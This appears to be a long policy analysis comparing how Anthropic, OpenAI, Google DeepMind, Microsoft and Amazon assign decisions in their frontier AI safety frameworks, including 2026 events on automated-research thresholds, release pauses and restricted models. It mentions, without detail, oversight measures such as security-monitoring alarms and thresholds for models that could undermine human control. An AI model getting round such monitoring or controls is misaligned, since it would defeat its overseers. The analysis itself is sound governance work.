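That is true, but the rewrite still changed who has to act. Under version 2.2, Anthropic needed the board's approval to change the policy before it could release a model without the required safeguards. Under version 3.4, the CEO and the RSO can approve such a release unless their case relies heavily on marginal risk. Calvin's criticism is therefore strongest when they judge the absolute risk acceptable on thin evidence.

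### Has AI doubled the pace of research?

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research tested these arrangements in the second half of 2026. A company reaches the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. For the second condition, Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, and automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

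"Twice the rate" means two years' normal progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice the rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9 = 81-fold. This is a much harder test to meet than doubling researchers' productivity.

Anthropic revised the definition on July 8, one week before the cutoff date for the models covered in its August Risk Report. The new text clarifies that the threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors hold overall progress steady. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had proved difficult to define. This explanation is reasonable, but the officers who propose changes to a threshold also approve the report on whether the company has crossed it.

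METR (2026) had already found, in its May review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. METR said that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its sample size and wording, and that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

The August report concluded that Anthropic had not reached the threshold, but SiliconANGLE reported that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before. The private version put Anthropic closer to the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one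 of the leading indicators in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97.

METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that they compared the recent rate of progress with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

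That range was too wide for any calculation to settle whether Anthropic had reached a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

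Anthropic changed its position within days. Its first amended prospectus, filed on November 2, warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. A second amendment, on November 10, announced that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that on November 9, in the system card for the newly released Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had given its uncertain view that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic rely on expectations as well as observations.

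The public does not know who made the determination. The filing attributes it to "we", and the policy uses the same word for threshold decisions. If the finding had first appeared in a Risk Report, the CEO and the RSO would have had to approve it and send it to the board along with their staff's comments. The policy sets out no such procedure for a finding announced in a securities filing.

Reaching the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Its plan at this level includes ambitious security research, comprehensive logging and analysis of its internal AI development, systematic alignment tests of its models, and better internal attempts to defeat its safeguards. Some of this was under way or complete before November. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on October 6 it met the goal for testing its safeguards.

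The plan also calls for outside review of Risk Reports, but Anthropic must obtain a full external review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated-research threshold. Anthropic has concluded that the company meets the threshold but that Mythos 5.2 does not. The RSO could therefore decide that the duty does not yet apply, but that would be hard to defend after Anthropic announced that it had reached the threshold. The next Risk Report is due by February 2027.

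On November 30, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Version 3.4 leaves the company free to pause whenever it sees fit, but does not specify who may end a pause or whether the RSO must agree.

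## OpenAI: the Safety Advisory Group recommends and leadership decides

At OpenAI, one person has the final say on a release, advised by the internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out this arrangement in its one-page Appendix B. The procedure applies to each new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks existing safeguards do not address, whereas Anthropic's centres on a report that comes out every few months.

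### How a case reaches the decision-maker

The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and major changes to existing models. It also covers AI agents that only staff will use, if they are a substantial advance in capability. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the SAG makes the final decision, one of the few it makes itself.

Staff first run automated tests and send the results to the SAG in a capabilities report. The SAG can find that the model has not crossed a threshold, or that it has and recommend safeguards. It can also ask for a "deep dive", slower and more expensive work such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts. OpenAI sets in advance the test scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold, but the SAG weighs all the evidence, including the quality of the tests.

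If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG also reviews a report on the planned safeguards and assesses whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Severe harm here means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above the 50 deaths or $1 billion in OpenAI's legal compliance document. The SAG can recommend deployment, request more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. It must try to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks, which may make it hesitate to recommend a long delay.

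OpenAI Leadership approves or rejects all of these recommendations. The framework is less clear about whether leadership can also reject the SAG's finding that a model has crossed a threshold. It uses the word "determine" for that finding, which suggests the finding is final, but it also gives leadership "all final decisions", so leadership can probably substitute its own finding.

### Who sits on the SAG

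OpenAI Leadership appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve one year, and leadership may reappoint them. The framework has no voting rule. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so a chair could recommend a release that most members opposed.

The framework does not give the members' names, number, or posts. It describes them as leaders from across the company, while OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the announcement of version 2, calls them "internal safety leaders". The difference matters because a group that included the head of product might give quite different advice from a group of safety specialists. OpenAI expects the chair to rotate, but neither of its frameworks records who has held the role. OpenAI could fix most of this by publishing the members' job titles, which would not require exposing individuals to outside pressure.

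SAG members also depend on the person they advise for their positions. A member who repeatedly recommends delays may not get a second term, and the framework does not protect members from removal during their first. Outsiders cannot check whether this makes members less willing to recommend delays.

### What "OpenAI Leadership" means

Appendix B defines "OpenAI Leadership" as "the CEO or a person designated by them". The term alone describes only a class of people, so this definition raises OpenAI to the top grade for explicitness on release decisions, with a note for delegation. The framework does not limit whom the CEO may designate or require OpenAI to disclose the choice. The CEO could delegate the decision to the executive responsible for the product's revenue, and the public might not find out.

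Leadership can also decide without the SAG. Under Appendix B, the group cannot "filibuster", meaning it cannot block a decision by failing to finish its review. The rule is reasonable, since an adviser who could stall would in effect hold a veto, and could delay an urgent safety measure as easily as a launch. But it goes further than it needs to, because leadership does not have to wait for a set period, show that the matter is urgent, or explain to the board why it went ahead without advice. A deadline for the SAG's answer would prevent stalling without making the advice optional.

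If a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, OpenAI can ask the SAG to process a report urgently, and the chair should coordinate with leadership on any immediate response. The August finding that Astra might be at the Critical level was similarly urgent. OpenAI reached it one night and announced it the next day.

| Decision | Who makes it under version 2 |
|---|---|
| A threshold is reached | The SAG makes the finding, though leadership can probably replace it |
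| Safeguards suffice | The SAG assesses them; the CEO or a designated person accepts the residual risk |
| Release outside the company | The CEO or a designated person |
| Use inside the company | The CEO or a designated person, if the framework covers the use |
| A pause | No specific rule, but leadership makes "all final decisions" |
| An exception | No specific rule; "we" may lower safeguards in response to another developer |
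| A change to the framework | The CEO or a designated person, after the SAG's recommendation |

The phrase "all final decisions" leaves fewer decisions unassigned than Anthropic's policy does, but it also concentrates authority. Anthropic's two officers must agree on a Risk Report, while OpenAI's CEO can decide without the agreement of anyone else in management. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, but leadership does not need its approval first.

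OpenAI's leadership also decides on changes to the framework itself, after the SAG reviews them. The CEO could therefore drop a requirement and then release a model that would have failed it, though the SAG would normally know about the change beforehand and the board could reverse it. At Anthropic, the board must approve a new version of the framework.

OpenAI may also adjust its safeguards if another company releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The announcement provides a check, but the framework identifies who makes the judgment only as "we". At Anthropic, by contrast, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must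 approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors.

### Two companies answer to the law

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 28, 2026, adds little about the people who decide, but it makes OpenAI OpCo LLC answerable for compliance with SB 53. It makes OpenAI Ireland Limited, the legal provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU, answerable for compliance with the EU Code.

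A regulator can tell from this which company to write to, but it does not mean that either company's directors approve releases. For deployment decisions, the document refers readers to Appendix B, which gives the decision to the CEO or a designated person. The Irish directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes, but the document does not specify whether they could keep a model out of the EU if the CEO wanted to release it there. If they cannot, the Irish company is legally responsible for a decision that someone else makes.

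The EU Code's presumed allocation also calls for executives who are responsible for the risk and at least one independent executive who monitors it. The Frontier Governance Framework identifies neither. For EU purposes, the framework is only the public summary of a longer document, so the European Commission's AI Office may know more than the public does.

Appendix B also leaves it unclear whether the SAG must assess harmful manipulation, which the legal document covers. Under the appendix, the SAG assesses the categories that the Preparedness Framework tracks, and these have not included persuasion since 2025. Leadership's general authority presumably extends to harmful manipulation.

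The legal document is much more specific about who may propose changes to it, including the SAG, the Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness, the Chief Information Security Officer, the Chief Compliance Officer, the General Counsel and executive leadership. OpenAI's legal staff oversee the process and determine which updates are necessary. OpenAI presents material updates to the Irish board and to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) "for oversight". The passage is headed "Update and approval process" but does not identify who approves updates.

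### The test scenario

OpenAI's safety staff would have a clearer way to get the extra testing they want than Anthropic's staff would. The new model would need a capabilities report before release, whatever the date, and the SAG would have to consider it. The framework expressly provides for more testing as one possible response.

People could still disagree about how to treat the inconclusive result, because the Preparedness Framework calls for a holistic judgment and has no rule for cases where tests cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. The Frontier Governance Framework states that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold in such cases "out of an abundance of caution". That does not commit OpenAI to doing so again, but the safety staff could cite both this practice and OpenAI's first response to Astra as strong precedents.

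Suppose the SAG accepts their argument and recommends a delay. The CEO or a designee could still release the model in two weeks. The framework requires a record of the SAG's decision and reasoning, but it does not require leadership to answer the SAG in writing or tell the SSC about the disagreement before launch. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information. The safety staff could therefore learn that leadership had overruled the SAG and report a concern if they thought the release broke the framework.

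Their position would also depend on which biological threshold was in doubt. The High threshold, like Anthropic's lower one, concerns help with known weapons. A model that crosses it needs misuse safeguards before an outside release but only security controls for use inside the company, so employees could keep using it. The Critical threshold concerns models that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new agent or make a biological weapon without human help. For that level, the framework's guideline is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

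### Who decided about Astra

OpenAI applied the same guideline to Astra for cybersecurity. Version 2 gives examples of safeguards for the High level but none for the Critical level, and it says OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. OpenAI had not published that update when Astra reached that level. This did not break a promise, since OpenAI had only stated an expectation, but it had to work out the safeguards while Astra was already in development.

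OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns. The large run resumed on August 28, after new requirements were in place.

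Some work on Astra continued under the stricter controls, so whether OpenAI followed the guideline to halt development depends on whether those controls amounted to the missing Critical standard. Under Appendix B, leadership would make that judgment.

The August announcement also set a more precise rule for pauses than anything in Appendix B. If OpenAI's monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Appendix B, by contrast, lets the CEO decide how to weigh such doubt. The August rule is only OpenAI's "current implementation", though, and it does not specify who may restart the work.

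On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Under Appendix B, the SAG assesses both questions before leadership decides. The announcement attributes both conclusions to "we" and does not mention the SAG or leadership. OpenAI released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

OpenAI may well have followed Appendix B exactly, but readers of the September 1 announcement cannot tell whether the SAG recommended the release or attached conditions, or whether the CEO made the decision personally. OpenAI could have disclosed all of this in one more sentence without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

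### The reported end of the Preparedness team

OpenAI changed the organisation behind these decisions in the same summer. The beta framework of December 2023 had set up the SAG and a Preparedness team. Two years later, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI was looking for a Head of Preparedness, who would develop threat models, run capability tests, set risk thresholds and determine when a model needed more safeguards or a restricted release. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework does not mention the post. The job description therefore gave one person a large part in work for which Appendix B makes the SAG and leadership answerable.

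According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president in July 2026, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face incident (relayed in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI described the change as streamlining.

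OpenAI denied the report on August 18, but the Financial Times did not withdraw it. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

Both accounts describe senior people handling separate risks, and they differ mainly over whether that arrangement still counts as a team. Constantin argues that no single team now considers all the risks together. That concern is fair, because a model's moderate abilities in several areas might combine into a serious risk. But Jain oversees all three areas, and under Appendix B the SAG should see the evidence on each of them. The reorganisation makes the SAG more important, which is another reason to publish its membership.

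These changes barely affect the written release procedure. Appendix B assigns its tasks to the CEO, the SAG and the "safety organization leader", and none of the tasks depends on a Preparedness team. However, "safety organization leader" could now mean either Jain or the new vice president. The procedure also relies on reports prepared for the SAG. The beta framework assigned that work to the Preparedness team, but version 2 does not specify who does it.

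The Head of Preparedness appears only in the legal document, as one of several people who may propose changes to it. If nobody holds the post, the others can still make proposals and OpenAI has not breached anything. If the framework had required the Head of Preparedness to approve each safeguards report, OpenAI would have had to fill the vacant post, amend the framework or breach it. A drafter can avoid that problem by stating who takes over a task when a post is vacant or abolished.

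OpenAI's statement mentioned a head of safety but no Head of Preparedness. If the latter post no longer exists, the list of people who may propose changes is out of date, and OpenAI's legal staff would decide whether it needs correcting.

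## Google DeepMind: councils exist, but the current framework does not say which one decides

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, requires internal approval before it releases a model that has reached one of its thresholds. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) assigns that approval to "the appropriate governance function", a term that the document's new glossary does not define. Another Google publication names a forum that approves model releases, but does not connect that forum to the term.

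### How the wording changed

| Version | Who accepts the risk before a release | Councils named | Governance section |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 17, 2024) | No one specified | None | None |
| 2.0 (February 4, 2025) | "The appropriate corporate governance body" | Three, as examples of bodies that approve response plans | One short paragraph |
| 3.0 (September 22, 2025) | "The appropriate governance function" | None | None |
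| 3.1 (April 17, 2026) | "The appropriate governance function" | None | One short paragraph |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) mentioned no decision-maker except "we". It committed the lab to act if a model reached a warning level before the right safeguards were ready. The lab would pause deployment or development, or take other steps, such as more precise testing, to keep the model from passing a threshold unprotected.

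Only Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) names councils. When a model reached a warning level, the lab would draw up a response plan and send it for approval to bodies "such as" its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" the Google Trust & Compliance Council. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks.) Under that wording, any of the three councils, or some other body, could have approved a plan.

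Releasing a model required a separate approval. Google DeepMind (2025) said in its announcement of version 2.0 that a model would become generally available only if the appropriate corporate governance body approved its safety case. Neither the announcement nor any version of the framework names that body.

The three names stayed in the framework for less than eight months. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) removed the governance section, including the AGI Safety Council's duty to periodically review how staff were implementing the framework. The lab now assesses its own adherence at least once a year, and unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review the result. Version 3.0 also removed the statement that a response plan might put deployment or development on hold.

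Version 2.0 required approval only for general release. Version 3.0 also requires it for other external deployments and some internal ones, so more decisions now depend on a body that has become harder to identify.

Version 3.0 was still the latest when SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Version 3.1 restored a governance section in April. The section's three sentences describe a "well-established and comprehensive" structure, responsibilities that are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", and legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures. This plausibly satisfies the statute's item on internal governance, and the second sentence closely resembles the EU Code's Commitment 8. But the section only states that responsibilities are allocated, without identifying who holds them or who finally decides an escalated dispute.

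An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the update an improvement overall, singling out the new lower thresholds and listing the governance section among the lesser changes. Version 3.0 had the lowest governance score among the seven companies' frameworks in the SaferAI study. The governance section's three sentences name no post or body, so they would probably not raise that score much.

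### What counts as acceptable risk

Google DeepMind uses two kinds of threshold. A Critical Capability Level marks a capability that could lead to severe harm without safeguards, and a Tracked Capability Level, new in version 3.1, marks one that could lead to significant but not severe harm. If testing indicates that a model has reached neither, the lab treats its risk as acceptable.

A model that has reached a threshold for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, must meet two conditions:

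- **Safeguards.** The lab must judge that they have reduced the residual risk of an external deployment to an acceptable level. It considers how well they work, how widely it will deploy the model, how often similar misuse has happened, and what other publicly available models can already do.
- **Security.** Protection of the model's weights must reach a recommended level, or the lab must judge it adequate for some other reason. One such reason is that it matches the security of comparable models. Another is that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

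When Google DeepMind judges the safeguards for models that could automate AI research, it considers the model's own tendencies instead of competitors' models. It applies the same test to high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research or building internal security systems.

Version 3.1 made these conditions firmer. Version 3.0 had introduced them with "for example", which left room for other ways for a risk to be accepted. Even so, the first condition is nearly circular, because a risk is acceptable if the lab assesses it as acceptable. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and it wants safeguards to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". Whoever applies such an open test therefore has a great deal of power.

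The allowance for comparable models adds to that power. If a competitor already offers a model with the same dangerous capability and weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind may conclude that its own release would add little risk. This is often sensible, since an attacker would probably choose the less protected model. But it can lead to "risk creep". Google DeepMind's framework does not require board approval for such comparisons, as Anthropic's policy can, or a public announcement, as OpenAI's does.

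The "appropriate governance function" decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. For the decision on whether security is adequate, the framework refers only to "we". This gap is notable when the lab is weighing the benefits of publishing a model's weights, because it could not recall them afterwards.

### The bodies behind the phrase

Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum is the best candidate for the unnamed function because it has the authority to decide. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, the forum reviews the company's model launches and "approves model releases". Applications built on the models go through separate reviews.

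The report does not specify who sits on the forum, who chairs it, how it reaches a decision or who can overrule it. It also does not specify whether "model releases" include internal ones, although the framework's glossary later used the same term for both internal and external releases. Google published the report two months before version 3.1 of the framework, so the lab could have named the forum there.

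The two DeepMind councils appear to have less authority over releases. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes the AGI Safety Council, then led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, as analysing risks and recommending safety measures. That role is advisory, although under version 2.0 of the framework the council could also have approved response plans.

Chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and senior director of responsibility Helen King co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council in April 2025. Dragan and colleagues describe the council as an internal review group that checks research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles and advises the teams involved. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) add that it reviews ethics and safety assessments and implements mitigations. Implementing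 mitigations goes beyond advice, but neither description includes the power to approve or refuse a release.

The Google Trust & Compliance Council seems from its name to belong to the parent company. Version 2.0 does not describe what the council does. A fourth body, the AGI Futures Council, only makes recommendations to management and the board.

The 2025 list of chairs may be out of date, because Google has since reorganised the lab. In August 2026, The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis had moved from chief executive of DeepMind to a strategic role as chairman, and that Koray Kavukcuoglu was leading the effort to deliver results faster. Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of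 about 90 people from DeepMind to the organisation that handles lobbying and public policy. Some people inside the company feared that the team would lose independence and become less able to identify risks in new models.

| Decision | Who makes it under version 3.1 |
|---|---|
| A threshold is reached | No post or body named ("we") |
| Safeguards suffice | The "appropriate governance function" for residual risk; "we" for security |
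| Release outside the company | The "appropriate governance function" must first accept the risk of a model at a threshold; Google's *Progress Report* has the Launch Review forum approving releases |
| Use inside the company | The "appropriate governance function" for high-risk uses of models at the AI research and misalignment thresholds; otherwise blank |
| A pause | Blank |
| An exception | The "appropriate governance function" may let a low-risk external deployment skip the full capability assessment; otherwise blank |
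| A change to the framework | Blank, though "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the new version |

Taken alone, the framework gets the lowest grade for explicitness on every decision. The *Progress Report* names a body for the release decision, which raises that decision to the second-highest grade, but Google could replace that body without amending the framework.

### The test scenario

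Google DeepMind sets warning levels slightly below its critical thresholds, and a model that reaches a warning level must undergo a closer assessment, with outside experts if needed. This rule would help the lab's safety staff, who could argue that an inconclusive biological test calls for such an assessment. However, if the lab decides that the model is still far from the threshold and its risks remain acceptable, its response may include changing the warning level.

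The framework has no rule for a result that neither establishes nor rules out that a model has reached a biological threshold. The threshold for stealth and situational awareness does account for this kind of doubt. A model reaches it if, because of the model's abilities, Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards.

Much therefore depends on an early finding about whether the model has reached a threshold, and the framework does not say which people make it. If they find that it has reached none, its risk counts as acceptable and the framework does not require the governance function to review the release. The Launch Review forum would presumably still see the release, but perhaps without a residual risk assessment.

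If they find that the model has reached a threshold, the staff's position is much stronger, because no external deployment may take place until the governance function has accepted the residual risk. The product team could not launch merely because two weeks had passed. This rule is clearer than Anthropic's procedure for releases between Risk Reports. The product team could still point to a competitor's less protected model, or propose a small private release first. Employees could meanwhile keep using the model, because the lab considers its ordinary controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, sufficient against misuse by insiders.

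An outsider can follow the dispute only as far as the Launch Review forum. The safety staff may have seats on the forum or may only submit papers to it. The head of the lab might be able to reverse the forum's refusal of the launch, but no published rule gives or denies that power. The framework does not require anyone to record the reasons for an approval or to tell the board about the disagreement.

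### Who held back Gemini 4 Argon

On September 30, 2026, Google announced that it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now and restrict access to it (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The framework allows this because it treats a small private deployment as less risky than a public one. But the announcement came from Google as a company, and readers cannot tell from the framework which body required the restriction or which one could lift it.

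Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October, with long chapters on threat models, capability tests, outside testing and safeguards. None of their headings refers to governance or approval, so the best place to start looking for a decision-maker is the passage "Overview of FSF Assessment". For an earlier model, Gemini 3, Google wrote only that "we ultimately deemed it safe to deploy".

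The Argon report finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, which bears directly on Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In version 2.0 of its framework, the lab gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of reaching that threshold. It dropped the figure in version 3.0 and now asks only whether progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Anthropic's difficulties with its own factor of two show that a number does not settle whether a threshold has been reached, but without one, even more depends on who interprets "substantially".

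### The case for flexible wording

A company of Google's size has good reasons not to send every decision to one named committee. A trial with a few trusted testers does not need the same reviewers as a worldwide launch, and an internal security tool may need different expertise. Names also go out of date, and OpenAI's legal document may still list a post that no longer exists. Google could replace the head of DeepMind and move its responsibility team in the summer of 2026 without making any name in its framework obsolete.

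These arguments support naming several bodies and providing for their successors, but they do not justify leaving the decision-maker unnamed. The word "appropriate" also lets management choose the decision-maker after a dispute has begun, and so take a contested release to whichever body is more likely to approve it. There is no evidence that Google has done this, but the framework would not prevent it.

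Confidentiality is also a weak objection, since Google has already said publicly that the Launch Review forum approves model releases. The lab could state this in the framework, along with the job titles of the forum's chair and of anyone who can overrule the forum, and which body takes over if Google reorganises again.

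## Microsoft and Amazon: decisions made inside existing responsible-AI programs

Microsoft and Amazon embedded their frameworks in programs that govern AI across the whole company, whereas Anthropic created a new post to run its framework and OpenAI created a new advisory group. At Microsoft and Amazon, the same reviewers, training, launch checks and reporting channels cover frontier models and other AI products. This keeps the frameworks short, but readers also have to look at the surrounding programs to find out who decides.

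Microsoft replaced its framework in February 2026. Amazon's dates from the Paris AI summit of February 2025, and the company does not appear to have published a newer version, although it promised to revisit the text at least once a year.

| Decision | Microsoft (February 2026) | Amazon (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold is reached | Blank | Blank, though the evaluation team reports any result above a threshold |
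| Safeguards suffice | "Executive Officers" or their delegates | "Senior leadership" |
| Release outside the company | "Executive Officers" or their delegates | "Senior leadership" reviews the evidence on a model above a threshold; otherwise blank |
| Use inside the company | Blank, unless "deployment" includes it | Blank |
| A pause | Blank ("we will pause") | Blank |
| An exception | Blank | Blank |
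| A change to the framework | Blank, though the Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews it | Blank ("we") |

### Microsoft's final decision

Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), staff first screen a model with benchmarks of general abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. If the model shows frontier capabilities, they assess it more deeply and rate each tracked danger as low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft may deploy a model rated low or medium with appropriate safeguards. A high or critical rating requires further review, and safeguards must bring the rating down to medium or lower.

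The results then go to the "Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program (or their delegates)", together with a recommendation to deploy. The recommendation has to make three arguments:

- Safeguards have reduced the model's risk to low or medium.
- The model's marginal benefits outweigh any remaining risk.
- The safeguards and documentation will allow secure and trustworthy deployment.

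The officers or their delegates make the final decision on the recommendation. They must also judge whether staff tried in good faith to find the model's full capabilities and reduce its risks. This duty makes it harder for an executive to blame a bad release on a weak report from staff.

The second argument gives the officers a lot of discretion because the framework does not specify whose benefits count or how to weigh them against a small chance of catastrophe. It also does not specify who writes the recommendation. If the team that built the model writes it, the officers may see only the case for release.

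Microsoft has not yet defined risk levels for two of the five dangers it tracks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It added both in 2026 and is still researching what level of risk to accept. An officer therefore has no published scale for deciding whether safeguards have reduced these risks to "medium".

### Which officers the phrase could mean

The framework capitalises "Executive Officers" but does not define the term. American securities rules use it for a company's president, the heads of its main divisions and functions, and others who make its policy. If Microsoft means the same thing, the term covers a small group at the top of the company, though their delegates could be much more junior.

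Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* suggests some names. It says management of responsible AI starts with CEO Satya Nadella and passes down through the senior leadership team. Vice Chair and President Brad Smith and Chief Technology Officer Kevin Scott lead the Responsible AI Council, where business leaders meet representatives from research, policy and engineering. Smith and Scott fit best, because the framework uses the plural and they jointly lead the most senior management body devoted only to responsible AI. But Microsoft describes the council as a forum for discussing hard problems and improving policy, and does not mention it approving models.

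"Executive Officers" probably doesn't refer to Natasha Crampton, the Chief Responsible AI Officer, because the framework gives her title separately when it assigns the review of changes. She could still be a delegate, as could Mike Jackson, whom Microsoft's *Responsible AI* identifies as head of AI governance, enablement and legal in the Office of Responsible AI. "Executive Officers" is very unlikely to mean the Deployment Safety Board, because Microsoft shared that board with OpenAI.

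If the executives are Smith and Scott, one comes from law and policy and the other from technology, which is a sensible balance. The framework does not require both of them to approve, and it has no rule for disagreements between them. Microsoft could clear up most of this by listing the posts in a footnote.

On the scale of explicitness, Microsoft's "Executive Officers" counts as a class of people, with a note that they can delegate. Stelling and colleagues were more generous, giving Microsoft 75% for defining who owns risks, the highest score of the twelve companies, because it assigns the authority to designated senior executives. That is a strength compared with Google DeepMind's "appropriate governance function". But an outsider cannot identify the executives, and may never learn that one of them delegated the decision.

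### The program around the officers

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI handles most of the program's day-to-day work. According to the Microsoft overview, it sets company-wide internal policy, defines governance structures, provides resources for adopting responsible-AI practices, reviews sensitive uses and helps shape public policy. Its main tool is the Responsible AI Standard, which turns broad principles such as fairness and safety into requirements for engineering teams. A team building an AI system records how it has met those requirements in an impact assessment.

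Microsoft rewrote the Standard during the past year. According to *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report* (Lagonsin, 2026), the new version has separate requirements for models, platform services and applications, and distinguishes between building a system and deploying one. This should suit frontier models better than a single set of rules for every product.

Some products also need a review for sensitive uses, such as those involving biometric data or critical infrastructure. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) covers the program for sensitive uses and emerging technologies in its chapter on release decisions. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses between July 2025 and June 2026, and nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features, or about ten every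 working day.

For models rated low or medium, the framework's tables allow deployment "in line with Responsible AI Program requirements", which are set out in other documents. The framework does not clearly exempt these models from the Executive Officers' approval, so the better reading is that any model that has had the deeper assessment needs their approval. But a team in a hurry could argue that the ordinary program is enough.

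### What Microsoft changed in 2026

In revising its first version, from February 2025, Microsoft kept the wording on who decides but changed several rules on when a decision reaches the officers and what evidence they see.

| Subject | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models that Microsoft must screen | Those it expects may have frontier capabilities, or trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those that frontier AI laws cover, and models it has substantially fine-tuned |
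| Repeating the deeper assessment | At least every six months | After a material change to the deployed model's risk profile |
| Outside evaluators | Involved "as appropriate" | Internal experts independent of the development team decide whether to involve them |
| Discussing improvements to the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |
| Publishing changes | At the time of adoption, "where appropriate" | Within 30 days for all material revisions |

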